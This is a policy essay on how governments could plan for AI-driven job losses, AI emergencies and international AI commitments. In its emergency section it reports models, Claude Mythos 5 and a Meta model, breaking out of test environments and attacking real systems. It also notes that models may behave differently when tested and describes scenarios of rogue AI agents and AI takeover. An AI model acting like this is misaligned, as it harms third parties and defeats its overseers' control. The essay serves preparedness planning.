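The Brussels think tank CFG suggests judging the risk of a large labour shock in Europe by what AI can do, whether displacement has begun, and whether economic conditions let automation spread. Planners would probably see warning signs in roughly this order: tests of AI on real work, business use, hiring and wages, and finally the unemployment rate. In the US Census Bureau's survey of business use, 25.0% of workplaces now use AI and another 28.2% expect to within six months.

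American data from 2026 show that whether payments start depends heavily on the indicator chosen. A trigger of 30,000 announced AI layoffs in a month would have started payments in May, when employers attributed 38,579 job cuts to AI, and stopped them by October, when the number was 1,265. A trigger based on graduate unemployment would not have started payments. A trigger of white-collar employment 4% below its old trend would have started them, though interest rates may have caused the shortfall. Occhipinti and colleagues propose watching the capital-to-labour ratio, but it rises whenever companies build data centres or a recession cuts working hours.

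A better main indicator is total wages, adjusted for inflation. It falls when companies lay people off, stop hiring or pay less. In countries where employers report each payroll to the tax office, officials can see the fall within weeks. Total wages also fall in an ordinary recession, but people who lose their jobs in a recession need income too. Proof that AI was responsible matters only for measures aimed specifically at AI, such as retraining for exposed occupations. A simple second test for those measures is whether output holds up while wages fall, since both fall in most recessions.

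The invented country might extend benefits and open training places when total real wages for a quarter are 2% lower than a year earlier, and begin its larger payments when the drop reaches 5%. These thresholds are illustrative, and officials should test any real ones against past recessions. They should also keep the definitions unchanged for several years so that figures remain comparable. The Census Bureau broadened its question about AI in November 2025, so its earlier figures are no longer directly comparable with its newer ones.

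The rule for ending a measure needs as much care as the rule for starting it. Since 1970 American law has provided extra weeks of unemployment benefit in any state where unemployment among insured workers is high and at least 20% above its level in the previous two years. After the 2008 crisis unemployment stayed high but stopped rising, so states were about to lose the extra weeks while people still needed them. Congress responded by letting states compare with an earlier year. If AI causes permanent losses, a trigger that measures only change will likewise end support once the losses stop growing. Comparing wages with a fixed base year avoids this.

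### Measures to have ready

Extending unemployment benefits is the easiest first step because the offices and records already exist. If the law is already in place, payments can continue without a break. Each extra six months costs the invented country 18 billion if nobody finds work. More time would help, because people displaced from jobs exposed to AI take about five weeks longer to find work, and those aged 35 and over suffer most, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*. But benefits generally go to people who have lost a job, and the missing workers in the Burning Glass estimate never had one. A plan therefore also needs support for new graduates, and for the self-employed.

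Wage insurance pays part of the difference when someone takes a new job at lower pay. The United States offered it to workers over 50 who had lost jobs to foreign trade, covering half the gap, up to a total of 10,000 dollars over two years. Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive found in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (2024) that the scheme got people back to work sooner and roughly paid for itself. If all 1.8 million people in the example found new jobs at 20% less pay, covering half the gap would cost 7.2 billion a year, a fifth of the cost of benefits. A country without such a scheme would probably need a year or more to build one, because officials must match each person's old and new pay. Wage insurance does not help people who cannot find a job, and governments could not afford it if everyone's wages fell.

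Governments like retraining, but the evidence for it is weaker. *Workforce in motion*, a McKinsey report (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), estimates that about 11 million American workers may have to change occupation over the next decade. Only one in seven could do so with little or no retraining, and about 85% of growing jobs require a credential. In 2017 the research firm Mathematica reported that a large randomised trial of American job training had found no gain in earnings from funded courses within 30 months. Colleges can add places in existing courses within a few months, but new courses take longer, and AI may be able to do the new job before the students finish. Short courses that lead to a licence in care or construction look safer than general courses in digital skills.

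Direct payments reach everyone, including people who have never worked. They are also the fastest measure if the government knows who people are and where they bank. But they are expensive. Paying every worker in the example 1,000 a month would cost 360 billion a year, which equals the government's labour tax revenue before anyone loses a job. A single payment of 1,000 would cost 30 billion. Direct payments therefore suit a short emergency, or a later stage in which AI has made the economy much richer and the government has found a way to tax it.

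Gene Sperling, who advised three American presidents on economic policy, would rather create jobs than rely on cash payments. Irwin and Brown report that he wants to spend revenue from AI-driven productivity on jobs in care, education and public services. Hiring all 1.8 million people at 30,000 a year would cost 54 billion, of which 16.2 billion would come back as tax. The net cost of 37.8 billion is only slightly more than benefits at half pay, but it excludes supervisors, buildings and equipment. Public employers cannot recruit that many people in a few months, so this is a measure for the second year. The programme could fail by giving people work that nobody needs.

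A government can also slow automation directly, for instance by reserving some jobs for people. In Korinek and Suh's 20-year scenario, a planner who wants wages to keep growing starts to hold automation back around year 14. This lowers output only slightly at first, but eventually the economy produces a tiny fraction of what it could have. An agreement to limit AI protects workers in a similar way, whatever its purpose, so a government that wants a higher limit should know which measures will replace that protection.

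### Getting the money out

The pandemic tested how well governments could deliver emergency income support. Britain announced its furlough scheme on 20 March 2020 and could take the first claims a month later because the tax office already had payroll records for nearly every employee. The United States sent its first direct payments about two weeks after Congress passed the law, but it added a flat 600 dollars a week to unemployment benefits partly because many states' computers could not calculate a percentage of each person's pay. The Government Accountability Office estimated that fraud in the expanded benefits cost between 100 and 135 billion dollars.

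A plan should therefore name the register that officials will use, estimate how many people it misses, and set how many claims the system must be able to handle each week. In the example, 1.8 million claims within a month would be about 450,000 a week. Officials can test that load with invented claimants long before real ones appear. AI could help process claims, but someone should check that the office can work without it, since an economic shock and a cyberattack could happen at the same time.

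### What governments have prepared

Most governments have so far prepared only to count job losses or to train people. Singapore went further in April 2025, when it began paying up to 6,000 Singapore dollars over six months to lower- and middle-income people who lose their jobs and keep looking for work. The scheme covers job loss from any cause and is Singapore's first unemployment benefit.

The European Union has a fund with something close to a trigger. A member state can apply for help when at least 200 workers lose their jobs within four months in a restructuring, including one caused by automation. In April 2025 the European Commission proposed opening the fund to people who are about to lose their jobs. The fund pays mainly for retraining and job search, and it is far too small for a national shock.

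Britain announced an AI and the Future of Work Unit in January 2026, and a target of training 10 million workers in AI skills by 2030. In the same month, China's labour ministry promised a policy document on AI and employment.

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the US administration asked the Labor Department to study the effects of AI on work and to use existing money for rapid retraining. In November 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced a bill that would make large companies report layoffs due to AI. New York State had already added a question about AI to its layoff notices in March 2025, and in the first months no company answered yes. Companies may have had no such layoffs, or they may have preferred not to disclose them.

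None of these governments has tied a payment to a measured effect of AI on jobs or wages. Singapore could do so most easily, by raising or extending its existing benefit once a trigger is met.

### Paying when labour taxes fall

A government can borrow to cover the first year or two of losses, and that may be enough if the losses are temporary, as in Korinek and Suh's fourth scenario. If they last, it has to tax something other than wages, most obviously the kinds of income that grew as wages fell.

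In the example, 72 billion in wages disappears. Suppose employers buy AI services that do the same work for a tenth of the price. They spend 7.2 billion and save 64.8 billion. If they keep the savings as profit and pay 25% tax on it, the government gets 16.2 billion. That replaces three-quarters of the lost labour tax but leaves nothing toward the benefits. AI services this cheap are a poor tax base, because a tax on them would have to be 300% to raise the full 21.6 billion in lost labour tax.

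Taxing profits also has problems, because companies can move them abroad and the tax often arrives a year after the layoffs. Competition may also turn the savings into lower prices, which helps consumers but leaves less profit to tax. A consumption tax would still raise revenue if prices fell, since people would spend what they saved on other things. Governments can also change its rate quickly. Germany cut its value-added tax in July 2020, less than a month after deciding to. But a higher rate takes money from the unemployed too, so the government has to return some of it through benefits.

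Occhipinti and colleagues mention an insurance fund that companies automating jobs would pay into. Unlike a profits tax, the fund would have money ready before the losses, but officials would have to decide which companies had automated a job and which had only stopped hiring. A small levy on all payrolls or profits, starting now, would be easier to collect. A levy of 0.5% of payroll would raise 6 billion a year in the invented country, which would need almost ten years of saving to cover one year of the shock.

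### States with no AI companies to tax

For many countries, hosting AI companies matters less than hosting the employers that save money by using AI. If a bank in a country without AI companies replaces its clerks with foreign AI, the country can still tax the bank's profits and its customers. The 16.2 billion in the example does not depend on who built the AI, though a country that hosts AI companies could also tax their sales to the rest of the world.

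A country that sells office work abroad is in a much worse position. The Philippine outsourcing industry, which includes call centres, employed about 1.8 million people in 2024, the same number who lose their jobs in the example. If an American client replaces a Manila call centre with AI, the savings stay in America, while the Philippines loses the wages, the tax on them, the local company's profits and the foreign currency that paid for imports.

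The Philippines has charged a 12% value-added tax on foreign digital services since 2025. Businesses can usually deduct the value-added tax they pay on purchases, so the tax raises money mainly from AI that consumers buy. A special tax on foreign technology companies would cover more AI sales, but the US government opposes such taxes, and Canada dropped its own in June 2025 to keep trade talks going.

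These states need to arrange money before the shock. They can save while the outsourcing industry is still earning, or negotiate a credit line that opens when export earnings from services fall by a set amount. The International Monetary Fund lent to dozens of countries within months in 2020, but such loans have to be repaid, and the lost outsourcing contracts may never come back. To cover permanent losses, these states would need a share of other countries' gains from AI, which is a matter for the international plans. Their domestic plans should at least state how much they would need from abroad and how many months they could pay benefits without it.

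## Planning for AI emergencies at home

Officials may have only hours to respond to a cyberattack on the water supply, whereas job losses and lost tax revenue build up over months. The emergency part of a domestic plan should cover AI-enabled attacks on infrastructure, the use of AI to make dangerous pathogens, and loss of control. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) limits loss of control to cases in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. A plan also has to cover milder cases, such as a model that escapes its test environment for an afternoon, because officials won't know at first how serious a case is.

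### National plans that name AI

China was the first country to prepare explicitly for AI incidents at the national level, according to The Strategist, an Australian security policy site. China's general emergency plan, revised in February 2025, calls for "mass monitoring and prevention" of AI security incidents, as it does for earthquakes and infectious diseases. That September, a national standards committee issued more practical guidelines for companies that offer generative AI. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2025) explain in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* that the guidelines define four levels of severity and ask companies to prepare, monitor, respond and recover. But the guidelines are recommendations, and Zhang and colleagues find that Chinese regulation still deals mainly with harmful content and ordinary security problems.

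The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), published in July, still treats AI as a chronic risk. According to the government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), the department responsible for a sudden risk, such as a power cut, must therefore show at every update how chronic risks like AI could appear in it or make it worse. A department could fulfil this duty through analysis alone, without preparing anything. The register does have new entries for harm that an AI-enabled attack could cause, including a cyberattack on a water company. Recovery from such an attack could take several months, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*.

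The risk register has no separate entry for loss of control. When an MP asked in February 2026 whether the next register would include it, the Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis answered that the technology department's separate AI risk register already did (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). Asked how departments coordinate their preparedness for loss of control, a technology minister described research programmes but named no coordinating mechanism (also in Parallel Parliament). In *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), the Cabinet Office promises that panels of outside experts will examine the country's readiness for its worst crises, and these panels could test an AI plan if a department wrote one.

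In the United States, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) urged the federal government to borrow from counterterrorism and pandemic planning, where officials also prepare without knowing what will happen or when. The think tank CNAS (2025) found that the administration's AI Action Plan still left open questions about who has the authority to act. Australia has no dedicated plan either. Open Forum's *Australia needs an AI crisis plan* warns that officials there might fall back on arrangements for cyber crises, which don't include everyone needed for an AI crisis.

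### Hearing about an incident in time

Governments depend mostly on AI companies for the first warning, and the reporting deadlines vary. California gives developers 24 hours to report an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's law gives them 72 hours to report safety incidents. The European Union's code of practice allows two days after lasting disruption of critical infrastructure and five after a serious cybersecurity breach, as Zhang and colleagues report.

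An incident from 2026 shows why these deadlines may be too long. During a cybersecurity test, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Its instructions described a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet. Anthropic described this and three other break-ins by its models in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). The company found no attempt at concealment, but judged that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

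A government would have needed the name of the package within an hour or two, so that the repository could remove it and warn anyone who had downloaded it. By the end of the day it would have needed to know whether the model was still online and whether other tests used the same faulty setup. It could have waited a few days to learn why the model ignored the evidence, though the answer matters because it determines whether fixing the connection is enough. Other companies also needed a warning. CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) that Anthropic was not alone.

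California's 24-hour rule would probably not have applied, since nobody's life was in immediate danger. Under a five-day deadline, the package could have spread for most of a week. A plan should therefore ask companies to report whatever they know within a few hours and send a fuller report later. European law already similarly requires operators of essential services to send an early warning within 24 hours and more detail within 72.

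A reporting deadline helps only if the company has noticed the incident. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, found no consensus on the best warning signs. Detection relies largely on developers' own tests, with limited outside checking, and models may behave differently when tested. Somani and colleagues want governments to consider mandatory reporting and to protect AI company employees who disclose risks. Most governments also lack people who can study an unfamiliar model quickly, and many people with that skill work for AI companies.

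### When the first sign is an illness

Company reports are less useful against biological misuse. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) points out that people can download open models, modify them and run them without any company watching. In such cases, the first evidence of misuse may come from a hospital.

*Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten runs of RAND's Viral Uplift exercise with 119 senior officials, analysts and other experts. In the scenario, an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while several states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. The participants' advice depended on whether they thought AI merely adds to the biological threat or transforms it, and whether they favoured restricting AI models or pursuing the people likely to misuse them. It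 also depended on how they weighed security against scientific and commercial progress, and what they thought would justify escalation.

Participants gave the highest priority to better biological surveillance and early warning. They also proposed monitoring the spread of dangerous capabilities and more intelligence and counterintelligence work. The playbooks from the exercises suggest how to use these measures to deal with the disputed judgements. According to ThinkTankWeekly's *Infinite Potential* (2026), a short summary of the report, the exercises indicated that containing advanced AI capabilities is probably infeasible, and participants preferred resilience, including more vaccines and treatments.

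The scenario may have encouraged that preference, since the virus is already out when play begins. Surveillance is still a safe recommendation, because a government would want early warning even if AI never contributed to an outbreak. Britain's register puts the chance of a pandemic from an unknown pathogen, whatever the cause, at 5–25% within five years.

A later RAND report proposes nine measures against AI-enabled biological weapons, including protecting sensitive biological tools and datasets. It also treats public health preparedness as a deterrent, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026). An attacker has less to gain if hospitals can contain the outbreak, but preparedness would not prevent an accidental release like the one in the exercises.

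Preventing AI emergencies requires governments and developers to share secrets, but few states have arranged for this. The commission argues that developers need threat information from the government to build good safeguards, and that agencies need access to advanced models to understand them. A plan should name in advance the company staff who may see classified information, because security clearances take months.

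### Deciding how serious it is

Once a warning arrives, someone has to decide whether it is an emergency, but Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold at which a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) notes that policymakers share no practical understanding of the term "loss of control", although it appears in Californian law and the EU's code. The scales for classifying incidents also differ. China's guidelines have four levels, the scale in the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* runs to level 5, and Gruetzemacher has three classes.

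Gruetzemacher also separates accidents from cases in which an AI system works against the people trying to stop it. For accidents, he recommends automatic circuit breakers, like the rules that halt trading when share prices crash. He says officials facing an adversary should escalate deliberately, since it will adapt to what they do. The distinction is sensible, but officials may not be able to tell in time which kind of case they face.

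*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of another RAND exercise, in which a cyberattack through vehicles, drones and water and power systems kills 26 people in Los Angeles. The players learn only a week later that uncontrolled AI agents are responsible. Until then, they favour incompatible responses depending on whom they blame, because they want to prepare for a wider conflict if China attacked but need China's help if the attacker is a rogue AI. They also find some measures that make sense in either case, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised.

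It would be safer to set the levels by effects that officials can observe, and leave the cause until later. A simple version could look like this:

| Level | What has happened | Who can give the order | What they can order | Order lapses after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A model has entered one outside organisation's systems | The developer | Stop the model and disconnect it | No limit |
| 2 | The developer cannot stop it, or it has reached several organisations | Head of the cyber agency | Suspend the service nationwide | 3 days |
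| 3 | Water, electricity or hospitals are failing in one region | A minister, with a second signature from outside the ministry | Shut down named data centres | 7 days |
| 4 | Services are failing in several regions despite earlier orders | Head of government | Disconnect whole networks | 2 days |

The levels and time limits are illustrative. Level 4 orders lapse soonest because they do the most damage. Any extension at levels 2 to 4 should require a vote in the legislature.

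### The power to shut systems down

Few governments clearly have the powers in that table. Britain's Civil Contingencies Act probably lets the government close a data centre through temporary emergency regulations, but officials would have to draft them first, and no government has ever used that part of the Act. In the United States, the Communications Act lets the president close wire communications after proclaiming a war or the threat of one. That condition could be hard to meet if the attacker were an AI agent with no state behind it. Other laws might apply, but lawyers would have to settle that during the attack.

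British parliamentarians have proposed a more direct power. *Alex Sobel's amendment*, from ControlAI, sets out a clause allowing regulations that could let a minister order the shutdown of data centres, or of AI systems they use, in an AI emergency. Computer Weekly reported that Sobel, a Labour MP, wanted the power for cases of "catastrophic risk" to lives, essential services or national security. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed a similar power in the House of Lords. Howse's *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (2026) reports that by September 2026 ministers were considering powers to restrict access to AI systems that seriously threaten national security.

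Legal authority would not be enough. ITPro's *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* objects that British firms rely on foreign technology. A minister in London can block access to a model that runs in Virginia but cannot switch it off. In the RAND exercise, players doubted that even the American government could shut down selected systems. They didn't know which machines were most vulnerable, and they would have needed help from the manufacturers, some of them abroad. A government therefore needs a current list of its large data centres, with the essential services that depend on each and the name of someone at every site who can carry out an order at night.

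### Preventing abuse of the power

A government with the power to shut down AI systems could also use it to shut down its critics' tools or threaten companies into cooperating. Internet shutdowns show how long such restrictions can last. India cut off internet access in Jammu and Kashmir in August 2019, citing security. Its Supreme Court ruled in January 2020 that the government could not suspend access indefinitely and had to publish its orders, but fast mobile internet did not fully return until February 2021. AI shutdown orders need an expiry date because court review can be too slow.

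Britain's Civil Contingencies Act has good safeguards on paper. Emergency regulations lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case, although ministers can make new ones. The regulations cannot ban strikes or change the Human Rights Act. But in 2020 ministers imposed the Covid lockdown under public health law instead, which let them act for longer before Parliament voted. Because strict limits on one power are of little use if ministers can use a looser one, a law on AI shutdowns should stop them from ordering shutdowns under other laws, except in war.

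The plan can add several safeguards without slowing the response much. The official should record the evidence and explain why a narrower order would not work. The government should publish the order within a few days, withholding only details that would help an attacker, and compensate businesses that did nothing wrong. It should not be able to use the power because of a model's political output, or to take over a model for its own use. Some of the RAND players also worried about civil rights and security if manufacturers built shutdown switches into many products. The security worry is serious because a hacker who gained control of the switches could cause the kind of emergency they are meant to stop.

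### Services, the public and recovery

Officials will hesitate to shut down a data centre if hospitals depend on it. Gruetzemacher argues that leaders are more likely to authorise drastic measures if they know the damage will be manageable, so backup systems make it easier to use the legal power to order a shutdown. Small Wars Journal (2026) recommends stocking medicine, fuel, food and water locally, and preparing hospitals to handle mass casualties when their IT is impaired. Governments often lack the authority to make private companies take these precautions, and may not know which companies share a supplier.

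If a water company automates its pumps and dismisses the people who could run them by hand, it no longer has a working manual backup. The national plan should require operators of essential services to keep enough trained staff to run a basic service without AI, and to practise doing so for a full day each year.

The public will need instructions it can trust. Britain sent emergency alerts to the phones of about 500,000 people during storms in January 2026, but phones might not work in a cyberattack, and AI can produce convincing false announcements. Radio and printed notices are slower but harder to disrupt at the same time. Officials should also agree on the main instructions beforehand. Some players in the RAND exercise thought citizens might have to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared citizens would wreck equipment the country needed for recovery.

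Recovery starts with deciding when it is safe to restore services, and few governments have made anyone responsible for that decision. Gruetzemacher warns that copies of a hostile system could survive on scattered devices and restart once the restrictions end. Companies losing money will press for an early restart, so the technical judgement should rest with an official who answers neither to them nor to the minister who ordered the shutdown. The government should restore services in stages, with water and hospitals before ordinary businesses, and be ready to disconnect them again.

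### Resilience as a national advantage

Jackson (2026) argues in the RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that these preparations could help a country win a race for advanced AI. They cost money, and a government that wants to win may see them as a distraction. Jackson describes five races, including those to develop the technology, use it in the economy and gain military power from it. The country that develops advanced AI first has only begun to collect the benefits, and accidents and misuse will use up part of them. Jackson sketches four futures, from large net benefits to large net costs. In the two middle ones, a country that gets AI later but has 5% lower costs from AI incidents ends up ahead.

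The result depends heavily on how large those costs are. Suppose AI is worth 100 a year to each country and the leader loses 98 of that to incidents, leaving a gain of 2. A runner-up that starts five years later with 5% lower incident costs gains 6.9 a year and overtakes the leader about seven years after the leader began. If incidents cost the leader only 20, the leader gains 80 a year and the runner-up gains 81. The runner-up would then overtake 405 years after the leader began, before counting what it spent on resilience.

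Jackson accepts that resilience matters less when the damage is small. His argument therefore works best if resilience is treated as insurance for governments that don't know which future they will get, including those that reject limits on AI. Countries outside the AI race have another reason to prepare, because accidents elsewhere can affect them even if they use little AI themselves.

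## Planning how the state will act toward other states

Governments will have to make some decisions about foreign AI before anyone has advanced AI. A small country must choose between renting foreign systems and paying for its own, and a rival of the leading state must judge how dangerous the lead is. Governments now mostly have to guess what other states will do. An international plan would give them a public statement to work from.

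### RAND's eight futures

In *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025) described eight ways AGI could change the balance of power. They defined AGI slightly more strictly than usual, as AI that can perform any intellectual task people can. They drafted scenarios from the existing literature and revised them after 26 interviews with AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers, including former policymakers. They chose the scenarios for their impact, not their likelihood.

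The scenarios differ in whether several developers race closely or one leads, and in who ends up with more power:

| Who gains power | Several developers race closely | One developer leads |
|---|---|---|
| The United States | Democracies share AGI and keep chips from their rivals | "The New '90s": Washington controls the best systems and decides who may use them |
| US adversaries | "Cold War 2": China draws level, and each side tries to lock other countries into its AI | "Authoritarian Advantage": China exports surveillance technology while unemployment and unrest weaken America |
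| Neither | "The Wild Frontier": cheap AGI spreads to companies, criminals and many states | "The AGI Coup": AI systems escape human control and take power together |
| Nobody, because development halts | "The Corked Bottle": an accident leads to a treaty, which both powers evade | "Mushroom Cloud Computing": China fears falling behind for good and risks war, perhaps over Taiwan |

The assumptions behind each scenario are more useful to a planner than the labels. In "The New '90s", AI is better at finding security flaws than at fixing them, so the US government takes direct control and limits who gets the technology. In the scenario where democracies share AGI, defence keeps pace with attack and wide use makes societies safer. A promise to share AI widely would therefore be reckless in the first scenario but sensible in the second. The cost of building AGI also matters, because two governments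 can settle much between themselves if only large states and companies can afford to build it, but not if it is cheap.

Pavel and colleagues wrote for American policymakers and measure success in their scenarios by American power. They mention another outcome, in which the United States and its adversaries both gain power relative to the rest of the world, but treat it as part of the first two rows. For most governments, that outcome would deserve its own row.

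### The questions a plan should answer

The futures in the table contain several kinds of trouble between states. A sudden military lead could let one country dictate to others, and fear of such a lead could tempt a rival to strike first. Countries that rely on foreign AI could lose access to it overnight. Most of the economic gains could go to one or two countries. An accident could also look like an attack. A government should therefore answer five questions in its plan:

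- Will it use a lead in AI to coerce other states?
- How will it respond if it suspects a rival of running a secret project?
- Who may use AI systems built in its territory, and on what terms?
- Whom will it warn of a dangerous incident, and how fast?
- What will it share of the gains?

### Using a lead, and fear of one

Pavel and colleagues compare China's position in "Mushroom Cloud Computing" with Japan's in 1941, when its government chose war over decline under American sanctions. They add that beliefs about AGI could cause a conflict regardless of what the technology can do. China's nuclear weapons and foreign trade might restrain it, but perhaps not if its leaders thought AGI would decide the country's future.

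A simple calculation shows what a promise of restraint can achieve. Suppose a rival thinks there is a probability p that the leader will coerce it, at a cost of L. A strike on the leader's data centres costs C, including retaliation, and ends the lead with probability s. If a failed strike changes nothing else, striking pays only when

s × p × L > C, or p > C / (s × L)

With L = 100, C = 30 and s = 0.6, the rival gains from striking if it thinks coercion is more than 50% likely. A promise that lowers its estimate from 60% to 40% would remove the reason to strike, provided the rival believes it. The leader can also limit the damage it is able to do. If this lowers L to 60, the threshold rises to 83%. But if the rival can use a deniable cyberattack, which lowers C to 10, the threshold (with L back at 100) drops to 17%, and few promises would lower the rival's estimate that far.

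The leading state could promise never to use AI to coerce anyone. That promise is easy to understand but hard to keep, because states routinely coerce each other with tariffs and sanctions, and allies who depend on the leading state's protection would worry about what it had given up. It could also promise nothing, which keeps its options open but leaves every rival to assume it will use AI to coerce them.

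A narrower pledge looks better. The leader could pledge not to use AI against another state's nuclear forces or their control systems, and not to attack civilian infrastructure in peacetime. The nuclear part matters most, because a nuclear state that expects to lose its deterrent has the strongest reason to strike while it still can. As a small precedent, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in November 2024 that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

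### Suspecting a secret project

In "The Corked Bottle", inspections are patchy, and governments watch each other for unexplained scientific breakthroughs or jumps in economic growth. Both are weak evidence of a secret AI project, since a country might have had good luck or a good year. A government should decide in advance whether it would respond to such a sign by asking for an explanation, restarting its own development, or trying to stop the project by force.

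A government that suspects a rival of breaking the agreement could ask for an explanation, which is the safest response if the suspicion is wrong but gives a real violator time. Resuming its own development would avoid an attack but could end the agreement over a false alarm. Sabotage might work fastest but might also start a war. The government could combine the milder responses in a published timetable. For example, the rival would have 7 days to explain and 30 days to allow an inspection, and if it refused, the government would suspend its own limits. The deadlines must be short compared with the length of a secret training run. The rival would then know that it could still prevent a race by letting inspectors in.

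### Access to foreign AI

A country whose hospitals, tax office and army all use foreign AI has given the supplier's government a way to put pressure on it. But refusing foreign AI can slow adoption, and *AI National Security Scenarios*, a workshop report from the Centre for International Governance Innovation, lists economic and military decline through slow adoption among the risks of AI.

The country leading in AI could sell every other country access to its systems for all but a short list of dangerous uses. That would spread the benefits fastest and give other countries less reason to build their own frontier systems, but some customers would misuse the AI. Alternatively, it could serve allies first, which rewards them but pushes everyone else toward a rival's systems. Keeping the best AI at home gives the most control and would probably frighten other states most.

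The terms for ending access may matter more to a customer than who gets access first. A supplier could promise twelve months' notice before cutting off any civilian service, except in war. It could also let customers keep a copy of an older model on computers in their own country, so that basic services would continue. A local copy protects customers better than a notice period, but someone could steal it or the customer could remove its safeguards.

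Timing also matters for security. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) points to programmes that let defenders use new models to find and fix software flaws before attackers get the same abilities, including a 30-day early-access programme of the US government. A foreign bank or hospital outside such programmes may have to start fixing its flaws later than an American one. A plan should therefore state which foreign operators get early access for defence, even if the government restricts everything else.

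The American government doesn't own the leading American models, so it can keep promises about access only if the companies cooperate or the law compels them. It should check that it has the power to keep such promises before it publishes anything on access.

### Warning other countries

After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, Soviet officials said nothing publicly for more than two days, until a Swedish power station had detected the radiation. Within months, governments agreed on a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents. AI incidents may leave no similar signal for other states to detect, and they can cross borders in minutes.

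A government could warn only its main rival, through a private channel. This would help prevent an accidental war. In the RAND exercise about Los Angeles, the players could have learned days earlier that the attacker was not a foreign state if whoever had lost control of the AI agents had sent them a message. But a private warning would not reach other countries exposed to the same danger. The malicious package that Claude Mythos 5 uploaded to a public repository was as available to programmers in Brazil and Germany as to those in China.

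If a government warns every signatory about an incident, details of a flaw may leak to people who want to exploit it. The government can reduce this risk by sending two messages. Within about six hours of learning of the incident, it would tell all signatories which systems are at risk and how to protect them. It could explain the cause later, in a fuller report to a smaller group. Governments may hesitate to admit that they have lost control of something, so the promise to warn other states should cover incidents where the cause is still unknown and should state that a warning is not an admission of fault.

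### Sharing the gains

Poorer countries would need large sums. American output is roughly $30 trillion a year, so if advanced AI raised it by 10%, 1% of the gain would be $30 billion. The Philippine outsourcing industry alone earned about $38 billion in 2024. A 1% share would therefore not replace the income that the Philippines could lose, even if no other country received anything.

Money is the most flexible thing to share, but governments have a poor record of sending it. In 1970 the United Nations adopted a target for rich countries to spend 0.7% of national income on aid, and in 2024 donors averaged less than half of that. Promises to share goods can also fail. The COVAX programme aimed to deliver two billion doses of Covid vaccine by the end of 2021 but did not deliver its billionth until January 2022, partly because producing countries kept early doses for themselves.

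A state could instead share the use of AI, for example by reserving some computing capacity for public health and education abroad. This costs less and is harder for a corrupt official to steal, but it doesn't provide money for unemployment benefits in places like Manila. A government whose country has no AI companies can also buy shares in foreign ones now, without waiting for other states to promise anything, although the countries most at risk have the least to invest.

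### Promises with and without conditions

An unconditional promise applies whatever other states do. For example, since 1964 China has promised not to use nuclear weapons first at any time or under any circumstances. A conditional promise applies only while stated conditions are met. For example, the United States has promised not to use nuclear weapons against states without them, provided those states belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and comply with it.

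Unconditional promises suit actions a state would want to take even if its rival behaved badly. Warning other states about a runaway AI system is one example, because they may be able to stop it. Keeping nuclear weapons under human control is another. Promises to limit AI development need conditions, since a state that limited its own development while its rivals did not could lose its lead and gain little safety.

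The condition attached to a promise must be something both sides can observe. "We will not train above the cap unless inspectors report a larger run elsewhere" is much clearer than "We will share our models while relations remain friendly", from which a customer learns almost nothing. Two conditional promises can also have no effect if each government waits for the other to move, so at least one of them needs to take a first step by a fixed date.

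### How three states' plans would differ

The same five questions would produce quite different plans:

| Question | Leading state | Closest rival | State without frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coercion | Rules out attacks on nuclear forces and civilian infrastructure | Makes the same pledge in case it takes the lead, and names the acts it would treat as an attack | States whether it will let others use its territory for an attack |
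| Secret projects | Publishes the steps before it would suspend its own limits | Offers inspections in return for the same access | Promises to report large training runs by foreign companies on its soil |
| Access | Sets terms of sale and notice before a cut-off | Offers an alternative supply, and promises not to use it for leverage | States which services it will never run on a single foreign supplier |
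| Warnings | Warns all signatories about its own systems | Does the same, and agrees not to retaliate before checking | Names an office that can receive a warning at any hour |
| Gains | Sets a formula for its contribution | Sets a formula that starts if it catches up | States what it needs and how it would spend it |

A rival state's promises are easy to obtain while it is behind, which is a reason to seek them early, even though they may look unimportant then. A leading state will accept limits more readily if it knows that any state that overtakes it would face the same ones.

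States without frontier AI have more influence than the RAND scenarios suggest. Fist and colleagues report that the White House believes the Chinese company Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model in Thailand, on Nvidia chips rented through a cloud service. If that is right, Thailand's rules on who may train models there matter to both the United States and China. The Netherlands, home to the main manufacturer of advanced chip-making machines, has even more to bargain with.

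### What Washington and Beijing have said

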